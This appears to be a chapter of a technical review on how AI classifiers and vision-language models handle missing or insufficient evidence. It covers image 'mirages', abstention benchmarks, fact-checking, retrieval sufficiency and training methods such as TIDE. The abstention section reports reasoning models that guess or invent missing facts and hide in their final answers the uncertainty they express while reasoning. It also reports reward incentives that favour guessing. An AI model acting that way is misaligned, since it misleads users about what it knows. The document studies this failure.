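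When offered "unknown" as an answer option, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B often chose it for noisy pictures but rarely when most or all of the picture was missing. They chose it for 78% and 81% of pictures with heavy noise, but for only 9% and 5% of pictures that were three-quarters black. With no picture at all, they chose it 0% of the time.

The models' probabilities were more informative than their choices. Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Without an image, this margin was close to zero on average. If this also holds for individual questions, a confidence threshold could catch cases where the image is missing but the model doesn't answer "unknown". It would be less useful for covered objects, where the margin shrank but usually still favoured "yes". The two-feature classifier behaved in the same way when it lost half of a large logit.

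### Signals inside the model

A model's activations may also show whether its answer depends on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The image was present, and the probes had to predict whether the model was using it.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model's response depends on the image, so researchers compared each response with what the model wrote when they removed the image. They labelled the original response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it responded that it couldn't answer without the image. To keep probes from relying on a question's topic, they collected pairs in which two wordings of the same question about the same image led to opposite labels. In these pairs, a slight rewording changed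 whether the model reported the missing image, which shows that refusals are fragile.

The table gives accuracy for probes trained on these pairs and tested on equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier reads | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| words of the response | 65% | 52% |
| activations with the image | 72% | 61% |
| change in activations when the image is removed | 92% | 77% |

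The activations contain some information that the model's words don't, but a probe that is right 61% of the time is a poor safeguard. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because those probes use activations from the run without the image, and their labels come from what the model wrote in that same run. Anyone who can run the model a second time without the image can read its response instead of using a probe.

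The labels are also uncertain, because a model may use an image and still reach the answer that the text suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages occur sometimes because the model answers from the text alone, and sometimes because it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't test it by changing the activations.

The software that sends the question can check for a missing file, so detecting one doesn't require a probe. Probes would be more useful for detecting when the model receives an image but doesn't use it.

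### Fact-checking after deleting part of the evidence

Researchers can delete one piece of evidence from a text and leave the rest natural. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues did this in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), using three classifiers built on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Each classifier reads a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia. In two of the three datasets, it can label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence to decide. The third dataset merges the last two labels into "not supported".

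They removed either a whole sentence or a part that the grammar doesn't require, such as a prepositional phrase, a subordinate clause, an adverb, a number or part of a date. For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. Without "heavily", the evidence still shows that he revised it, but not how much. The remaining text is fluent, so it doesn't look damaged the way a masked photograph does.

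Atanasova and colleagues used only claims that all three classifiers had labelled correctly with the full evidence. From the shortened versions, they took 1,000 where all three still classified the evidence as sufficient, 1,000 where all three classified it as insufficient, and 1,000 where the classifiers disagreed. Human annotators then judged each one.

| Classifiers' verdict on the shortened evidence | Cases that people judged insufficient |
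|---|---|
| all three: sufficient | 430 of 1,000 |
| disagreement | 823 of 1,000 |
| all three: insufficient | 972 of 1,000 |

When all three classifiers judged the evidence insufficient, they were almost always right, but when all three judged it sufficient, they were wrong 43% of the time. Disagreement among them was a useful warning, but it couldn't catch the 430 cases in which all three made the same mistake. The classifiers detected a missing date modifier 63% of the time and a missing adverbial modifier only 21%. These rates apply to a sample that Atanasova and colleagues balanced by the classifiers' own verdicts, so they don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

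Some classifiers relied little on the evidence. On one dataset, BERT gave a definite verdict on 36% of the test claims even when it received no evidence.

To improve detection, Atanasova and colleagues generated extra training examples from each claim and its evidence:

- a positive example, which adds an irrelevant but similar sentence to the full evidence
- negative examples, which omit something important or contain only the irrelevant sentence

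Contrastive training moves the network's internal representation of the original evidence towards the positive example and away from the negative ones. A simpler method, also tested, adds the examples to the training data with the appropriate labels. The table gives BERT's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on the shortened evidence.

| Training | FEVER | HoVer | VitaminC |
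|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 59.5 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| with the contrastive loss | 65.8 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| with the examples added as data | 67.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 |

Both methods made BERT more cautious but also slightly improved its fact-checking with full evidence. However, the method accepts a shortened text as a negative example only if the other two classifiers find it insufficient, so an omission that all of them miss never enters the training data.

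Systems can also abstain when they have enough evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, studied a newer fact-checker that searches for evidence, asks a language model for a verdict and then applies validation rules. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. The language model had received all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and the rules overturned its definite verdicts on the other 18. A safeguard against missing evidence can therefore cause many false abstentions, and on one dataset the rules lowered accuracy by six points.

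### Retrieved documents without the answer

Many systems search for relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the documents sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it while in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels for sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

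Models abstained less when they were given documents. Their abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop was desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining.

Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would be a poor rule, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they filled in a missing step or guessed correctly between two options.

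Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is right. A logistic regression learns from past answers how much weight to give each, and the system abstains when the predicted probability of error is too high. As an illustration, let $q$ be the model's confidence and let $s$ be 1 if the documents are sufficient and 0 otherwise. Suppose the regression gives

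$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-3q-s)}}$$

At a confidence of 0.8, the predicted error is 20% with sufficient documents and 40% without. If the system accepts a predicted error of up to 30%, the minimum confidence for answering depends on the label and is 0.62 with sufficient documents and 0.95 without.

Using a regression to combine a model's confidence with a label for whether the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 2% to 10% over confidence alone, at the same coverage. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B on one dataset at the strictest thresholds, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset at about 70% coverage. On a harder dataset, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency label had no weight in the regression and accuracy did not improve. Fine-tuning models on examples with the answer "I don't know"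 was less reliable, and the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Underspecified questions and reasoning training

Sometimes the question itself lacks the necessary information. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including many of this kind. They made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

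Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Average recall was almost the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained for. They often invented the missing information. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

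The reward used in training is a plausible cause. If a model scores 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and an abstention scores 0, so the model should always guess. Under Chow's rule, an abstention is then penalized as much as an error, which reduces the confidence threshold to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect the reward. They compared models published after each stage of training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. But abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example responses. They suggest that those examples contained too few incomplete questions.

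The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more false abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying problem, but it is an improvement that is easy to add.

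More recent work indicates that reasoning training need not have this effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on AbstentionBench and on pairs of school mathematics problems in which only one problem lacked a necessary fact. Abstention improved when the reward also favoured efficient reasoning.

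## Training models to decline incomplete inputs

Training can deal with missing features in two ways. It can make a classifier use more of the evidence, so that it labels an untreated patient correctly even when no drain is visible. It can also make the classifier abstain when there is too little evidence, as when an x-ray leaves out the decisive part of the lung.

### Training against the worst deletion

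Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers to withstand the loss of any $K$ features. They had in mind camera pixels that die and spam filters whose keywords go out of use. During training, an imaginary opponent sets $K$ features of each example to zero and picks the ones whose loss does the most harm. If $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1) and $w$ the weights, these are the features with the largest contributions $y_i w_j x_{ij}$ to the right answer. Let $s_i(w)$ be the sum of those $K$ contributions. The objective minimises the loss under the worst deletion, which makes it a minimax problem:

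$$\min_w\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i\,w\cdot x_i + s_i(w)\big)$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets how much errors count. An example adds no loss if its score still favours the right label by at least 1 after the deletion.

In the x-ray classifier, the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung are each 1 when visible and 0 otherwise. With $K = 0$ and a large $C$, training gives both features a weight of 1 and the classifier a bias of −1, so an x-ray with only one feature scores 0, a tie. With $K = 1$, both weights are 2 and the bias is still −1, so either feature alone scores 1 in favour of "collapse". Deleting the drain from a treated patient's x-ray produces the features of an untreated patient, a case missing from the training data.

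This raises confidence along with accuracy, but the higher confidence is unjustified when the remaining feature is unreliable. The classifier now also predicts "collapse" from a drain alone, even if the lung has healed. When both features are outside the frame, it still predicts "no collapse".

Globerson and Roweis measured error rates but not confidence. They trained on 50 examples of each of two handwritten digits, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. Their method's errors rose more slowly than those of a standard support vector machine, which is the same method with $K = 0$. On one collection of emails, their method made fewer errors even with no words deleted. On another, once more than about 20 of the 185 words were deleted, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. They chose $K$ on held-out data with the same number of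 deletions as the test data, which a developer may not be able to do.

### Deleting features at random

*Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) argues that the worst case is very unlikely in practice, and instead minimises the average loss over random deletions. Input dropout approximates this average by sampling, deleting each feature with probability $q$ every time an example is used in training.

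The effect on confidence can be worked out for the x-ray classifier. Suppose collapsed and healthy lungs are equally common, and that complete x-rays of a collapse show both features. After random deletion, an x-ray with one visible feature can only have come from a collapsed lung, so the ideal confidence in "collapse" is 100%. An x-ray with neither feature came from a healthy lung or from a collapse that lost both, which happens with probability $q^2$. The ideal confidence in "no collapse" is therefore

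$$\frac{1}{1+q^2}$$

This is 96% for $q = 0.2$ and 80% for $q = 0.5$. With $q = 0.5$, a threshold of 90% rejects the cropped x-ray. It also rejects every complete x-ray of a healthy lung, unless the model has a separate input that marks what is outside the frame.

Dropout has the same weakness as worst-case deletion when the remaining feature is a shortcut. It trains the classifier to predict a collapsed lung with 100% confidence from a chest drain alone, because every drain in the training data came with a collapsed lung.

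### Balancing the scores with and without a drain

If the training data contains some untreated patients and some healed lungs with a drain, a developer can penalise dependence on the drain directly. Kina and Petersen's recalibration needs to know whether each new x-ray shows a drain. They also propose a penalty that needs this information only during training. Let $R$ be the predicted probability of collapse, $G$ the presence or absence of a drain and $Y$ the true label. The training loss is

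$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sigma_G\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid G, Y{=}1]\big) + \sigma_G\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid G, Y{=}0]\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation between the two groups. If patients with a collapsed lung score 0.9 on average with a drain and 0.5 without, the first standard deviation is 0.2. To reduce it, the network has to score treated and untreated patients more alike.

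The table shows AUROC with and without the penalty. The cues agree when the collapsed lungs have a drain and the healthy ones don't, and conflict when the reverse is true. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are pretrained medical image models. Kina and Petersen kept them fixed and trained a small classifier on top of them.

| Network | Cues agree | Cues conflict |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, second x-ray collection | 0.99 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
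| MedSigLIP | 0.89 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.86 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

The two pretrained models did better on images with conflicting cues than on those with agreeing ones. The penalty may have overcorrected, so that a drain now makes these models less likely to predict a collapse, though each test set had only 100 images. All three networks improved on untreated patients but did worse on the cases that ordinary training handled best.

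Because the penalty acts on average scores, it should reduce over-confidence when a drain is present and under-confidence when one is absent. But equal averages can come with very different numbers of confident errors. Kina and Petersen did not test abstention.

### Outlier exposure

To teach a classifier to be unsure, a developer can show it inputs that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers with the objective

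$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

where $K$ is now the number of classes. The second term is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all of them. With ten classes it is then 2.30, compared with 6.12 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally.

Hendrycks and colleagues used unrelated web images as the outliers for classifiers of small photographs, and Wikipedia sentences for text classifiers. They then tested how well softmax confidence separated familiar inputs from kinds of unfamiliar input other than these outliers.

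| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the training reduced the share of ordinary CIFAR-10 images rejected from 34.9% to 9.5%. Exposure to natural photographs also made a house-number classifier better at rejecting quite different inputs, such as emojis and letters from street signs.

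The results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a classifier for 100 ImageNet classes still had an FPR95 of 69% after training with 800 other ImageNet classes as outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers may not match unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the known classes.

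Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on inputs the classifier should answer. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. But Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on inputs whose appearance had changed while the label stayed the same. An image of an untreated collapsed lung is one such input, so training a classifier to be unsure about strange images could make it less accurate for these patients.

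An empty snowfield is a good outlier for training the wolf-dog classifier because neither label is true. A cropped x-ray works less well because it resembles an x-ray of a healthy lung, so one term of the objective raises the model's confidence in "healthy" while the other lowers it.

### Why a vision-language model can ignore the image

Vision-language models can decline in words, so training can give them a target response for inputs that lack evidence. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) built a method called TIDE on this idea in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They start from an account of why models describe images they never received, descriptions that Asadi and colleagues named mirages.

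Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The lowest possible cross-entropy for a model that uses the image is $H(A \mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty that remains when both image and question are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The first proposition states that the difference is the conditional mutual information, which is the information the image adds to the question:

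$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If the answer is "yes" half the time, ignoring the image raises the average loss by 0.693 per question. If it is "yes" 99% of the time, the increase is only 0.056. The proposition shows that the loss may barely penalise a model for ignoring the image, but not that training produces such a model.

How much images improve accuracy depends on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues asked five commercial and open models the same questions with and without images. On average, images raised accuracy by one percentage point on a set of medical exam questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents.

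The second proposition is that the ordinary loss does not depend on how the model responds to blank or unrelated images, since the training data contains none. Two models can have the same loss even if one declines questions about such images and the other invents an answer. The two-feature classifier had the same problem with feature combinations that never occurred in training.

Ahmed and colleagues then assume that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

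$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat p(v \mid q)\,dv$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image and $\hat p(v \mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to image $v$ given $q$. This assumption would explain why mirages so often contain alarming diagnoses, because people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong. The proposition doesn't depend on the assumption.

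### The contrast in the theorem and the one in training

TIDE's first stage is meant to make the model's answers depend on the image. The theory defines the evidence advantage of an image as the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the right answer:

$$\mathcal{A}(v) = \log\frac{p(a \mid q,v)}{p(a \mid q,\varnothing)}$$

The contrastive loss compares the correct image $v_0$ with $K-1$ wrong ones:

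$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathcal{A}(v_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}e^{\mathcal{A}(v_k)}}\right]$$

A model that ignores the image gives every candidate the same advantage, so its contrast loss is $\log K$ for $K$ candidates, or 1.61 for five. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the image carries any information about the answer, no such model minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the contrast loss.

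That result is weaker than it sounds, because the first proposition already implies that a model that ignores the image fails to minimise the ordinary loss in this case. The contrast can only make the difference larger. Another part of the same theorem implies that it adds at most $\lambda\,I(A;V \mid Q)$, so the extra penalty is small when the image gives little information about the answer.

TIDE also doesn't train with this loss. Its first stage compares a representation of the question with representations of five candidate images and never uses the answer. This stage adjusts only the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model. The theorem doesn't cover this version.

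Ahmed and colleagues tested the theorem's loss in a preliminary study. On a small set of training questions, the model's accuracy at picking the image that supported the right answer rose from 75% to 94%. But it still produced mirages for 71.8% of inputs without valid evidence, down from 75.9%. The term for the missing image is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out, just as a constant added to every logit cancels in softmax. The model therefore did not learn how to respond when no image supports an answer.

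### Adding blank and wrong images

The second stage supplies the missing training examples. Each question appears four times:

- with its own image and the right answer
- with a black image and a sentence stating that the image is blank
- with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest x-ray, and a sentence stating that it doesn't show what the question asks about
- with a wrong image from a different domain and the same sentence.

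If $d_u$ is the target response for an invalid image $u$, the loss is the average over the four cases:

$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(a \mid q,v)\big] + \sum_{u}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(d_u \mid q,u)\big]\Big)$$

Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 3,000 questions with four images to make 12,000 training examples, and trained only small adapters added to the language model. They tested the trained model on 1,000 other questions from ten domains, including x-rays, documents and video frames, again with four images each. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a caption of the image each model had received. A response to an invalid image counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the problem or described what the image actually showed.

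The experiments covered 15 configurations of ten base models, some trained with several random seeds. In every configuration, training lowered the share of invalid inputs that produced a mirage, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The judge overcounted mirages, finding them in 39% of responses compared with 25% by human labels, based on a sample of 420 weighted to match the full set. By the human labels, one model's mirage rate still fell from 39.4% to 11.8%, so the effect is real even if the judge's rates are too high.

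The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| wrong, different domain | mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| wrong, same domain | mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| correct | false abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most remaining mirages involve wrong images from the same domain. A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, but it has to compare the details of the image with the question to reject the wrong chest x-ray.

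### The price in false abstentions

The four runs used the same data and settings but differed widely in how often they declined valid images.

| Run | Mirages | False abstentions | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| seed 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

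The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. One InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of all 15 configurations, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of valid images.

Which run is better depends on how often images are missing or wrong in use. Three quarters of the test inputs were invalid, a far larger share than most systems would receive. If 200 of 10,000 questions had an invalid image, then at the rates in the table, seed 1 would produce 18 fewer mirages than seed 0. But it would also decline about 1,990 more valid questions and give about 610 fewer right answers.

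A developer can adjust this balance after training. Both decline sentences start with the same token, so adding a constant to that token's logit makes the model more or less likely to decline. On a separate development set, this reduced seed 2's false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. At equal rates of false abstention, the mirage rates of seeds 0 and 2 differed by at most 2.7 points, so most of the variation between these two runs came from their different thresholds.

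Ahmed and colleagues also tested a simpler safeguard. They used SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reject poor matches before the untrained Qwen model answered. On the development set, this gave 6.0% mirages and 25.8% false abstentions, about the same as seed 2, but accuracy on valid images was 38.4%, compared with 45.4% for the trained model. On the other base models, which produce more mirages to begin with, TIDE usually did better at the same false abstention rate.

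### Whether the training carries over

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on seed 2 with some examples left out, to find out which ones matter. The table shows mirage rates for each kind of image and false abstentions on valid images.

| Training examples | Blank | Same domain | Different domain | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
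| valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| valid and same-domain wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| valid and different-domain wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| all four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| unanswerable questions, valid images | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on valid images made the model answer nearly everything. Adding blank images to the training data taught it to decline only blank images. Training on wrong chest x-rays taught the model to reject photographs of documents, but training on photographs of documents worked less well for rejecting wrong chest x-rays. Teaching the model to refuse other kinds of questions didn't help much either. The model in the last row had learned to decline questions that no image could answer, such as when a picture was taken, but it still answered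 most questions about invalid images.

Randomly drawn wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones, with an overall mirage rate of 5.8% compared with 6.1%. Adding TIDE's first stage, the part that the theorem was meant to justify, barely changed the mirage rate on this model (6.0% with both stages) but raised false abstentions from 22.2% to 29.2%. Nearly all of the reduction in mirages came from the examples that the second proposition calls for.

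The training carried over well to new domains. When Ahmed and colleagues left each domain out of training in turn, the average mirage rate on the omitted domain was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method trained on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark where they built the wrong images differently, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on details of the image, TIDE made no clear difference.

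Partly hidden evidence is a harder test because the image is the right one and only part of it is missing. Ahmed and colleagues covered the centre of valid images, which the model had never seen in training. They report abstention and accuracy over all questions, so the accuracy on answered questions is the reported accuracy divided by the share answered.

| Part of the image covered | Abstention, untrained | Abstention, TIDE | Accuracy when answering, untrained | Accuracy when answering, TIDE |
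|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 29% | 50% | 62% |
| 25% | 13% | 39% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 19% | 51% | 37% | 52% |
| 75% | 26% | 67% | 35% | 53% |

The trained model abstained much more often as the image was covered up, and its remaining answers stayed more accurate than the untrained model's. This is partly because it declined more often from the start. With three quarters of the image covered, nearly half of its answers were still wrong.

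A cropped x-ray may be harder still, since nothing in it looks covered. Contrastive training for fact-checking had a similar limit with text, since it could use only omissions that other classifiers had detected. TIDE's remaining mirages were most common for chest x-rays, where a wrong image is hardest to tell from the right one. In the preliminary study, domains with more mirages on same-domain images also tended to have more false abstentions (rank correlation 0.82 over ten domains). A model that can't detect whether the decisive evidence is present makes both errors, and changing its threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.
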